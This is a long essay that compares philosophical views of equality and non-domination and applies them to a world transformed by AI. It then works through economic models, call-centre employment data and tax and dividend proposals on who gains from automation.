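Parfit's examples measure well-being, so each extra unit is an equal benefit to whoever gets it. Income is different, because ten dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The logarithm might therefore only describe how income turns into well-being, and in that case a utilitarian would choose (220, 60) too. A believer in priority would give the poorer group further weight.

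Rawls's difference principle gives absolute priority to the worst-off group, and Parfit treats it as an extreme version of the priority view. Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a single society, and only alongside equal liberty and fair equality of opportunity. Applied without those limits, it selects (70, 70), where the worst-off group has the most. It also ranks (40, 40) above (300, 20), so a world that followed it would give up the technology rather than let its owners keep nearly everything. The logarithmic rule reverses that ranking because it counts the owners' gain as larger than everyone else's loss.

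Rawls argued for his rule by imagining people who choose principles without knowing which position in society they will occupy. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position. But someone with an even chance of being in either group might risk getting 60 instead of 70 for the chance of getting 220. Rawls's caution makes more sense when the worst position is slavery or starvation than when it is a slightly smaller income. Experiments can test what people choose when asked.

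Parfit also found that Rawls gave three different answers about gains that cannot be shared. Suppose everyone could have 70, or half could have 70 and the other half 90, with no way to redistribute the extra 20. Different passages in Rawls imply that the unequal outcome is worse, equally good or better. Parfit thinks Rawls's real view was that it is better, since people who cared only about their own prospects would have no reason to refuse it.

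### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected equality as a goal in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units are available. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but eight could survive if they got five each. Frankfurt argued for sufficiency instead of equality, the view that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level does not matter in itself.

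If 50 is enough, everyone has enough in both (220, 60) and (70, 70). Sufficiency gives no reason to choose between them, although total income is twice as high in the first. In the other two outcomes, (300, 20) and (40, 40), some people have too little, and which is worse depends on how we measure failure. Half the people have enough in (300, 20) and nobody does in (40, 40), so (300, 20) is better by a simple count. But the average shortfall across the whole population is 15 in (300, 20) and only 10 in (40, 40), so giving up the technology is better by that measure.

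The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Only equal sharing passes at 65, and no outcome passes at 75. At 75, a simple count ranks (300, 20) and (220, 60) equally, although the poorer group has three times as much in the second. Frankfurt did not propose a single figure. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that for him having enough meant reasonable contentment, which may vary with a person's aims and circumstances. It also argues that his original arguments for the doctrine have critical problems. A standard based on contentment seems especially risky for a global scheme, because people who have grown used to very little may be content with it.

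Sufficiency is still useful for urgent decisions. It directs attention to people who lack food or medicine, and helping them doesn't require first settling on an ideal distribution.

### Levelling down

Strict egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Someone who cared about nothing else would be indifferent between (70, 70) and (40, 40). Most egalitarians also want people to be better off, so they would choose (70, 70).

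But if the world moved from (220, 60) to (40, 40), the gap would vanish and everyone would be poorer. Egalitarians can call this a terrible decision, but if they think inequality is bad in itself, they must also say that the change would be good in one respect. Many people find this absurd, and Parfit calls it the levelling-down objection. His most vivid version involves blinding everyone who can see, without helping anyone who can't. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he says nobody should be blinded for the sake of equality, because equality is not all that matters.

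Parfit took moderate egalitarians like this seriously. If inequality grows without harming anyone, some people must have gained, and a large increase in inequality requires large gains. Moderates can therefore hold that the gains always outweigh the inequality in such cases. For example, they might prefer (100, 200) to (100, 100) but still prefer (100, 100) to (70, 200). Parfit (2012) later denied that this reply avoids the objection, because a theory can rank outcomes correctly overall and still be implausible about what makes them better or worse.

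Other egalitarians avoid the objection by saying that inequality is unjust only when it results from wrongdoing, but this limits what they can say about the world as a whole. Parfit imagines two halves of humanity before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, each unaware of the other, with one at a well-being level of 100 and the other at 200. Nobody has wronged anybody, so these egalitarians cannot say that it would be better if everyone were at 140. Those who give priority to the worse off can say this, because they think a benefit to the worse-off half matters more wherever those people live.

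Priority is therefore the easiest of these views to apply globally, and it does not favour making everyone poorer. Large gaps can still do harm, and the levelling-down objection doesn't show otherwise. Parfit himself lists putting some people in the power of others among the bad effects of inequality. If the group on 220 can use its money to control the group on 60, the gap is bad for the poorer group, which is a reason to reduce it even if inequality is not bad in itself.

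### What should be equal

Income is only one thing people might want to equalise. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for equality of resources. He imagined shipwreck survivors who use equal numbers of clamshells to bid for everything on their island until nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Bad luck such as illness would still leave people unequal, so Dworkin wanted the state to compensate them for misfortunes they would have insured against if everyone had faced the same odds. Beyond that, people would have to live within their means, so someone who develops a taste for champagne could not demand a larger share than someone who is happy with beer.

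Giving everyone an equal share of computing power would roughly follow Dworkin's approach. But like a free AI account, that share would be worth little to people who could not use it.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen therefore looks at capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be, such as being healthy, literate or active in community life. A wheelchair user may need more money than someone who can walk to be equally mobile. Capabilities are a better measure than access of whether a technology has helped, but they are harder to count. The idea is also too broad to define what a society owes its citizens. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that being good at cards is a capability, but that society has no obligation to provide free card lessons.

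Anderson narrows the list by asking what equality is for. In her view, the movements that fought for it were mostly opposing hierarchies in which some people could command, exclude or humiliate others. She mentions gay and lesbian people who wanted to appear in public without shame or fear of violence, and disabled people who objected to public spaces that shut them out. Money alone would not have met either demand. She defends a form of relational equality, on which people are equal when they relate to each other as equals and nobody is subordinate. Everyone should have the capabilities needed to escape oppression and to take part as an equal citizen in politics, work and public life. This requires food, shelter, medical care and education, but not equal incomes.

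Anderson might accept (220, 60) if 60 were enough for all this and the richer group could not buy control of the poorer one. She would reject (70, 70) if people had to beg an official for their 70.

Her theory concerns the citizens of a democratic state, who owe one another the conditions of freedom because they govern together. She explains in less detail what a citizen of Chad could demand from a company in California. But her ideal is easier to extend across borders than her argument for it, because a company can put people in another country at its mercy.

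### The kindly master

In an interview with Persuasion, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit describes an image the Romans used to explain freedom. A slave has a kind master who never punishes him and lets him live more or less as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because he can live this way only while his master allows it.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) concludes that freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will, even if they never use it. He contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit accepts the comparison but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he wants, so a person who can walk through every door still depends on the doorkeeper's goodwill.

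Suppose one company owns the world's most useful AI, and everyone gets the same excellent service free and the same income from the company's profits. This world is equal by every measure of material benefit. But if the company can cut off anyone who criticises it, and no court or election can stop it, its users are in much the same position as the slave. Pettit also counts deception and manipulation as interference, and the company could deceive or manipulate people through the advice its AI gives.

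The power to stop giving someone a gift may not be domination. On Pettit's account, an offer that people can refuse adds to their options without taking any away, so a company does not dominate people simply by offering them a free service. This changes when they come to need the service. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a free person is secure in the basic liberties, which include managing your own affairs, communicating with others and having access to material resources. He adds that the list varies with a society's technology. If people could no longer find work or deal with a government office without AI, the power to withdraw it would be a power over their basic liberties.

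For Pettit, this freedom requires enough protection, through law and social norms, for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. If the protection had to be absolute, everyone might always be dominated, because a large enough crowd could overpower any individual. A company could therefore remain powerful as long as its users had reliable ways to stop it from abusing that power.

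The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper problem is subordination, in which one person ranks below another. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can subordinate or be subordinated, and only if the people involved register the difference in power in some way. A very modest owner who never used or welcomed his power might therefore avoid subordinating anyone, if nobody deferred to him. Pettit's view fits AI companies better, because he holds that an organisation can dominate people however well it treats them.

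People in severe need may reasonably accept help from a company that answers to nobody. A mother whose child has malaria may care more about getting treatment than about whether depending on the company leaves her dominated. Someone who moves from 20 to 60 a week may gain more control over her life than she loses by depending on the company. Pettit's theory supports this view to some extent. He holds that a person cannot be free to choose an option she lacks the capacity to take, so hunger and illness already rule out much of the freedom he values.

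It would be wrong to withhold treatment until a fully accountable institution could provide it. But although the mother's acceptance shows how badly she needs the medicine, it is little evidence that the company's power is legitimate. Anderson similarly argues that contracts can create relations of domination even when both sides agree to them. Severe need justifies putting provision first for a time, but not making the owner's power permanent.

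Some kinds of help also create less dependence than others. Nobody can take back a vaccination or a literacy course, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. But a company can switch off an online service overnight. When two kinds of help would do about as much good, people in severe need have a strong reason to prefer the one the giver cannot withdraw.

### Whose ethics

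A company that trains a model has to decide how the model will answer questions about blasphemy, abortion or what children owe their parents. If there are no shared standards, people in most countries will get the company's standards rather than those of their own culture. Shared standards give them something to appeal to that the company did not write.

Another reason to want such standards is that some harms cross borders. Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum, in *A World of Views* (2014), oppose imposing a common set of values, but they warn that one person with modest means could develop a lethal biological agent, and that a local outbreak can spread through the world's transport networks. People may also need protection from their own community, since even a very old tradition can be one that half its members would leave if they could.

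The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best evidence that agreement is possible. Forty-eight states without a shared philosophy voted for it in 1948, while eight abstained and none voted against. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. Peng Chun Chang, who had widened the article on science, also helped remove the words "by nature" from the first article so that nobody had to accept a particular theory of where reason and conscience come from.

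Despite its name, the agreement was not fully universal. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned the drafters against a statement based only on the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Many of those countries later joined human rights treaties as independent states. This partly answers the objection, but governments that sign treaties do not always speak for their people.

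The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought morality was the same for everyone, but he did not want a single world government. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he warned that a state that absorbed all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He proposed a federation of free states that would renounce war with one another, and a right for visitors to arrive in a foreign country without being treated as enemies. He accepted that a world republic might be more rational in theory, but settled for the federation because states would not give up their independence.

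Modern governments can enforce laws over distances that were unmanageable in 1795, and AI could help them do so with far fewer officials, so part of Kant's warning is now weaker. Another part is more worrying, because Kant expected a universal monarchy to break down eventually, and it might last if machines could do the work of its police and administrators.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer objected to uniformity for a different reason. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that goods such as money, medical care, education and political office mean different things to people, so each should be distributed by its own principle. Medical care should go to the sick, for example, and office to the qualified. Walzer accepts that some people will have more money and others more influence, but he considers it unjust when success in one sphere lets someone dominate the others.

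One of Walzer's examples is the town that George Pullman, a maker of railway sleeping cars, built for his workers near Chicago in the 1880s. It had good houses, parks and a library, but Pullman owned all of it and ran it without an elected government. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered his company to give up the property that it did not need for manufacturing. Walzer agrees with the principle behind the ruling, because owning a factory does not entitle anyone to govern the people who live around it. The same objection would apply to anyone who owned an AI system that a whole country relied on, however well the system worked.

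Walzer also thinks that goods have different meanings in different societies, and that a society is just if it follows its members' shared understandings. This is much harder to accept. He applies it even to a caste system, if its members really share the beliefs behind it. But people at the bottom may only appear to agree, because disagreeing is dangerous. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer himself relies on a small set of moral ideas that cross cultures. He recalls watching marchers in Prague in 1989 carry signs reading "Truth" and "Justice", and understanding at once what they meant, although he did not share their whole culture.

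Veitas and Weinbaum want much more variety. They imagine a future of abundance in which humans, machines and mixtures of the two hold many different worldviews, exchange parts of them and form temporary alliances. There would be no nation states and no world government, and people could belong to several groups at once and easily leave any of them. Their main argument, drawn from evolution, is that nobody can predict which ways of living will work in a fast-changing world, so it is safer to try many, let failures stay local and copy what succeeds. They point to open-source software such as the Apache web server, which eight programmers started in 1995 and which ran about half the world's websites by 2013.

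The argument is a good reason to avoid one fixed morality, since any mistake in it would affect everyone, but it is a weaker guide to who would have power. Veitas and Weinbaum say that the rules of their system would coordinate people but are not designed to protect the weak from the powerful. People would fund the projects they liked from their own resources, so the rich would decide more. Veitas and Weinbaum also note that wealth can be so unevenly spread that one person could in theory own more than everyone else put together. Abundance might make this inequality harmless, but only if nobody could take the abundance away.

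The scheme also needs a common platform to connect the groups and maintain the conditions of abundance. Whoever controlled that platform would be Pettit's doorkeeper for the whole world. Veitas and Weinbaum want the platform to have no centre, but they describe how the internet, which began as a network of fairly equal parts, came to depend on a few huge companies.

### One government, one morality or common rules

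Some global problems require common rules. If one country bans AI tools for designing pathogens and its neighbour sells them, the ban gives little protection. Common rules do not require a world government, however. States already follow treaties on aviation, post and radio frequencies, partly because each of them loses if the system breaks down. Rules against dangerous AI would be harder to enforce, since a state might gain by cheating. A world government could enforce them more reliably, but nobody could escape it if it became unjust. Shared inspection and penalties agreed between states would be a better first attempt.

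People can accept common rules without sharing the same morality. A Catholic, a Confucian and a utilitarian can all support a ban on engineered plagues for their own reasons. Many other questions need no common answer. For example, an AI tutor in Riyadh can teach religion differently from one in Stockholm without harming anyone in either city.

But common rules must have some moral content. Even in the world that Veitas and Weinbaum describe, someone has to stop groups from imprisoning members who want to leave, and make sure that those who leave can feed themselves. That requires a small shared morality: a right to leave, protection from violence and some guarantee of material support.

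The difficulty is greater for children. Suppose a community forbids its daughters to use AI for learning, in a world where most decent jobs depend on it. A ten-year-old cannot use her right to leave, and by eighteen she may have nowhere to go. Protecting her would mean overruling her parents on a matter they consider sacred, and people in other countries would have to justify this on moral grounds that the parents do not accept.

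## Economic models of who gains when AI does most of the work

The comparison of four outcomes started with invented incomes of $300 a week for half the world and $20 for the other half. Economists use models to try to explain how a technology that makes the world richer could divide income so unequally. These models focus on the labour share, the part of total income that pays for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which is everything productive other than labour, such as machines, buildings and software. Most people can sell their labour but few own much capital, so a fall in the labour share usually makes incomes less equal.

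### When automation lowers wages

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that separates three effects of automating some of those tasks. The first is displacement, which lowers demand for the people who used to do them. The second is higher productivity, which makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and firms may need more people for the remaining tasks. For example, a translation agency whose software writes the first drafts needs fewer hours of human work per page, but it may still hire more people if lower prices bring in five times as many pages. The third is that new tasks may appear.

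The outcome for the whole economy depends on how easily machines can replace people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) illustrate this with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more. If hammers could swing themselves, accumulating them would no longer have this effect.

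The usual measure of how easily machines replace workers is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly firms switch between the two when their relative cost changes. If σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is capital and L is labour. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and capital per worker doubles. Capital's share then falls to 25% if σ is 0.5, but rises to about 49% if σ is 2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. Past accumulation has therefore tended, by itself, to raise labour's share of income. If AI pushed σ above 1, further accumulation would lower that share. Wages would still rise as capital accumulated, but more slowly than total income.

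Even very capable AI might not reduce labour's share of income if people must still do some necessary tasks. Suppose machines do everything in a hospital except the tasks that patients insist a person do. Once the rest is cheap, the hospital can treat many more patients, and it will compete hard for the few people who can do those tasks. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could even rise in this case.

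Land, energy or minerals might also limit production, in which case much of the gain would go to their owners, and workers would share in it only if they owned some. Falling prices are more promising for workers, since a person whose wage drops by 10% is still better off if the things she buys become 20% cheaper. But AI is more likely to lower the price of legal advice than the price of land, and poor families spend much of their income on food and housing.

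### A poor region in a richer world

Suppose world income is 100 and the labour share is 60%. A poor region has 20% of the world's people and supplies 20% of the world's labour, but owns only 2% of the world's capital. Now suppose AI triples world output and the labour share falls to 10%.

| | Before | After | After, with a 5% levy on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| World income | 100 | 300 | 300 |
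| Region's wages | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Region's income from capital | 0.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Region's receipts from the levy | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Region's total income | 12.8 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Region's share of world income | 12.8% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The region becomes poorer even though the world becomes three times as rich. Its capital income grows almost sevenfold, but from too low a base to make up for losing half its wages. The levy raises 13.5 worldwide, and the region receives a fifth of that because it has a fifth of the people.

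If Y is world income and s is the labour share, the region's income before any levy is Y × [0.20s + 0.02(1 − s)]. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If output triples, the region loses only if the labour share falls below about 12.6%. At 20%, it would earn 16.8, well above its starting income. At 10%, it would still avoid a loss if world output rose to about 3.4 times its original level instead of tripling, or if the region had owned 2.6% of the world's capital instead of 2%.

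The example also assumes that the region's workers earn as much as workers elsewhere, which probably overstates their wages. Under these changes, a region loses if its share of the world's wages is more than about 7.7 times its share of the world's capital. A region with 5% of the wages and 2% of the capital would gain, because it had less wage income to lose. The countries most at risk are therefore those that have raised their wages through trade but have not yet acquired much capital.

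The region would break even if the things it buys became about 11% cheaper relative to everything else. The total doesn't show divisions inside the region, where a few families might own all the capital and everyone else might live on the 6.

A levy of 2.9% would restore the region's old income of 12.8, which could satisfy people who care only that nobody loses in absolute terms. People who want to stop the gap from growing would need a levy of about 56%, which would restore the region's old share of world income. Both figures assume that a tax authority can tax all the world's capital and that the levy does not reduce output.

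### Development that depends on cheap labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, asked whether AI could undo the progress that poor countries have made by selling cheap labour to the rest of the world. In their model, a developing country has only workers, who make simple goods such as textiles for export. Rich countries combine these goods with capital to produce everything else, according to the formula Y = K^α L^(1−α). The exponent α is capital's share of income, and it rises when an invention lets machines take over some tasks.

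The wage is (1 − α)Y/L, so the invention pushes wages up by raising output and down by reducing workers' share of it. Suppose α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the world has two units of capital per worker, measured so that the invention becomes worth using at one unit, output rises by 7% and wages fall by 11%. With ten units, output rises by 26% and wages rise by 5%. Workers therefore do better if capital is already very abundant when the invention arrives. If wages fall, the poor country gets less for its textiles but still has to pay for imported food, so it can become poorer in absolute terms while the world as a whole gets richer.

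In the longer run, higher profits encourage owners to invest, and more capital tends to raise wages again. In the simplest version of the model, Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers must eventually gain, because labour is the only input that investment cannot increase. This result may not hold if something else is also scarce, since landowners or people with rare skills may take more than the entire gain, leaving workers worse off. It also fails if machines can replace workers completely, because nobody will then pay a person more than a machine costs to do the same work.

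Exporters of oil and other natural resources face a similar danger, because AI might help the rest of the world use less of what they sell. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that this could be good for the climate but disastrous for a country that buys its food with oil revenue.

Korinek and Stiglitz worry most that developing countries will lose the one development strategy that has worked repeatedly in the past half-century, exporting cheap manufactured goods. Advisers once told South Korea to grow rice, because that was what it was good at, but it built factories instead. Manufacturing exports gave East Asian countries jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and a chance to learn, and they moved on to more complicated products. If robots in rich countries can make the simple goods, a country that wants to follow South Korea may never get started. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has developed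 far enough that it may be among the winners.

They wrote before chatbots became widely used, but their theory does not depend on how capable AI was in 2021. Its main weakness is that it gives the conditions under which a loss would happen without showing whether the world meets them.

### Evidence from call centres

Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that services, including call centres, might partly replace factories as a source of export income. They added that work companies can easily send abroad may also be easy to automate. Call centres are therefore a good place to look for early signs that automation is reducing this income.

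The workforce data company Revelio Labs estimates that the world's call centres employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Its report *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, compares each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier. Employment fell only in the latest eight of the 70 comparisons. The decline started in rich countries at about the time chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

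Revelio Labs also followed people in those middle-income countries who left call centres for other jobs. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. This casts doubt on the hope that workers will simply move into better-paid jobs, although Revelio Labs does not show how many would have done so without AI.

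By contrast, outsourcing employment is growing in the Philippines, which has one of the world's largest outsourcing industries. Its industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact centres and business process firms in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to economist J.C. Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). The association has cut its best-case 2028 target for the wider outsourcing sector from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million. The article notes that the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year. The new one requires about 4%, close to the sector's 3.7% growth in 2025, so the cut may only correct an unrealistic forecast.

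Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine count includes business process work that Revelio Labs may not classify as call-centre work, and it stops at the end of 2025. Companies could also be closing call centres in rich countries and sending some of the remaining work abroad, which would give the Philippines a larger share of a shrinking total. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, by Rogelberg (2026), fits this explanation.

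Punongbayan points out that total employment does not isolate the effect of AI, since an industry can replace some workers while hiring others, and might have hired more without AI. He cites a study in which AI let customer support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. Companies could then handle the same number of problems with about 13% fewer workers, but employment would stay the same if cheaper service led clients to send 15% more work. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also slow hiring in Manila for reasons unrelated to AI.

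A decline of 5.3% in nearly three years is far smaller than the collapse Korinek and Stiglitz feared, and the growth in the Philippines counts against the claim that AI has already ended development through exported services. But AI systems that work for hours without help are very recent, so neither source provides much evidence about what happens when such systems can handle nearly every call.

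### If labour stops mattering

Trammell and Patel consider a more extreme future, in which AI and robots can do all the work people do. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital raised wages and lowered returns, which kept inequality in check. They argue that this would stop happening under full automation, and Piketty would then be right.

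The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In Trammell and Patel's figures for the United States, it is 0.42 for incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be distributed much more like wealth. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could then reach 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

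Small savers may also be unable to buy the most profitable assets. Ordinary people usually cannot buy shares in private companies, such as AI start-ups. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

Trammell and Patel also think poor countries would mostly stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. If production no longer needed workers, countries' relative incomes per person would roughly follow the capital per person they started with. The poor region in the worked example has 20% of the people and 2% of the capital, so its income per person would remain at about a tenth of the world average. It could still grow richer in absolute terms if the world economy grew enough.

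In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. For that to happen, he argues, machines must be perfect replacements for people at every task, or capital must grow faster than labour income forever. The second requires each additional machine to earn enough for someone to buy it, however many already exist. A shortage of land could eventually prevent this.

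Rapid progress could prevent it too, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year. If savers also want a 3% return for waiting, investment will keep growing only if new machines earn 33% a year indefinitely. Otherwise it will eventually level off, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that the key assumptions in such debates often go unstated, and are sometimes false or absurd.

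Albrecht is right that a labour share of zero is an extreme case. The poor region can lose long before labour's share reaches zero, but it does much better in his middle cases. If output triples and capital receives 70% to 80% of income, the region earns between 16.8 and 22.2, compared with 12.8 at the start, though its share of world income still falls by about half. The size of the labour share therefore helps determine whether the region becomes poorer or only falls further behind.

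### What governments could tax

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that such a tax could hurt workers while labour still matters. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and governments take 20% of the return, investments must earn 6.25% before tax, so nobody will fund those that would have earned 5.5%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. Even a global tax would have this effect, because people can avoid it by spending instead of saving.

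In the worked example, the 5% levy helps the region as long as it reduces world output by less than about 18%. Under the formula that Korinek and Stiglitz use, with capital earning 90% of income and savers refusing any lower return, a permanent 5% levy would eventually reduce output by about 37%. The region would then earn only 8.7, less than it would without the levy. This is an extreme case, because it assumes that savers cut back without limit and that owners cannot deduct the cost of replacing old machines. But even a small tax on capital can do harm, especially when capital earns nearly all income.

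Governments can reduce the damage by taxing rents, which are profits above the level needed to make an investment worthwhile. Korinek and Stiglitz say that technological progress gives some people large gains they did nothing to earn, so taxing them need not discourage anyone. One method is a tax that lets companies deduct new investment in full. At a rate of 5%, it lowers both the cost of a machine and the income from it by 5%, so an investment worth making before the tax is still worth making.

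In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital alone. But it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, and they want to spread ownership as well as income. A consumption tax could therefore share the material benefits while leaving control of the machines with a few people.

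Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, so a tax on them cannot raise more than that. Pogge's global resources tax would face the same limit. Land and minerals otherwise seem ideal to tax, since their owners cannot move them abroad or produce less of them.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing AI directly, through the tokens that language models produce. At a 10% rate, a provider that charged a customer $1 for tokens would pay 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used them. Cloud companies would check the token count. If they could not verify it, officials would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself.

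The main alternative to a tax on tokens is a tax on compute. Irwin and colleagues accept that a compute tax may be easier to check, but point out that a company could halve its tax by finding a way to produce the same answer with half the calculations. They think a tax on tokens would follow the value of the work more closely. They acknowledge a practical gap in their proposal, since a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no provider to report its use. Providers could also pass the tax on to customers, some of whom can barely afford AI already.

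A token tax would also miss much of the damage that worries Korinek and Stiglitz. Suppose an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI. The tokens are used in the United States, so the Philippines cannot tax them, even though its workers lost the jobs. Irwin and colleagues would in any case exempt AI that one business sells to another. Their tax would help the Philippines more when Filipinos subscribe to a foreign chatbot, although the subscribers might end up paying most of it.

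### Owners in other countries

A government can tax the people who gain from AI and pay those who lose, if both live in its country. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that no institution can do this across borders on the necessary scale, and that governments mainly look after their own citizens. Fortune (2026) lists current proposals, including taxes on wealth, tokens and compute, and large tax cuts for workers, but an American tax cut would not directly help a worker in Manila.

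Poor countries also find it hard to tax the foreign companies that sell to them. A multinational can put its software under a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have that subsidiary charge the others high fees to use it, so that little profit appears where the customers are. Korinek and Stiglitz propose to stop this by dividing a company's worldwide profit among countries according to a formula. The share that poor countries could tax would then depend heavily on what the formula counted. If it counted only sales, a country with many users but little money would get a very small share.

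A small country can do little by itself, since some technology companies are worth more than its annual output. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend that developing countries negotiate together. Irwin and colleagues similarly suggest that groups of willing countries adopt token taxes, because the United States and China could pressure any country that acted alone. They recall that when European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs.

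Full automation would make capital still harder to tax. Today a factory needs workers with the right skills, which limits where a company can put it. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories could go almost anywhere. Fast growth would also let owners shift their capital abroad by reinvesting their returns there, without moving existing machines. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and she starts putting all her returns into the other. At a 5% return, she would have twice as much capital in the lower-tax country after a little over eight years. At a 100% return, it would take less than a year.

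Other countries can punish a tax haven today because its economy is usually small. If capital alone produced growth, a haven that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous, and nothing in their economic argument supports it.

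Some measures need less cooperation. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend that poor countries spend on roads, health care and care for the elderly, which provide useful services and employ many people. They also propose shorter patents in poor countries, where inventors would lose little because they make most of their money in rich ones. Shorter patents would help more with new drugs than with AI, because a company can keep its model secret without a patent.

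### What a worldwide dividend would require

The chipmaker Nvidia earned a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate it would earn about $261 billion a year, which would come to about $32 each if divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people. A 5% levy on that profit would pay each person about $1.60 a year.

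A dividend of a dollar a day for everyone in the world would cost about $3 trillion a year. If governments took half of all AI profits to pay for it, those profits would have to be about 23 times Nvidia's current annual profit. If they took 5%, AI profits would have to be about 229 times Nvidia's, or roughly $60 trillion, about half of everything the world now produces in a year. Nvidia's profit doubled over the past year. If total AI profits started at Nvidia's level and doubled every year, they would be large enough to fund the dividend in four and a half years with a 50% share, and in nearly eight years with a 5% share. If they grew 20% a year, it would take about 17 and 30 years respectively.

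A broader tax would need much less growth. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If capital receives 40% of it, a 5% levy on all capital income could pay everyone about $290 a year, provided that nobody avoided the tax or saved less because of it. If output tripled and capital's share rose to 90%, as in the worked example, the same levy would pay nearly $2,000. What is taxed therefore matters at least as much as how quickly AI companies grow. Under a windfall clause, a company commits in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Such clauses could avoid the need for a world tax authority, but they would cover only the companies that signed them.

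AI profits are also a poor measure of how much people gain. If competition forced AI companies to sell medical advice at close to cost, they would have little profit to share, yet a family in Malawi that could use the service might gain far more than $32 a year. A company with no competitors could charge the same family a high price and then return part of the money as a dividend. The family would get a larger dividend than under competition, but it would be worse off and more dependent on the company.

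## How unequal control of AI could become unequal power

Power is concentrated when a few people, companies or governments can impose their will on the rest without effective checks. Many firms are rich and influential without having this kind of power. A family that relies on one company for medical advice is in a weak position, but that reliance alone does not give the company control over the country. By the sensible standard set in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain both how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

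Checks on power include elections, courts, strikes and rival companies. Writers on AI have described several ways these checks might fail, each based on its own assumptions.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need may have done more than elections to make states serve their citizens. States had reason to build schools if they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. Even dictators have had to keep their police reasonably content.

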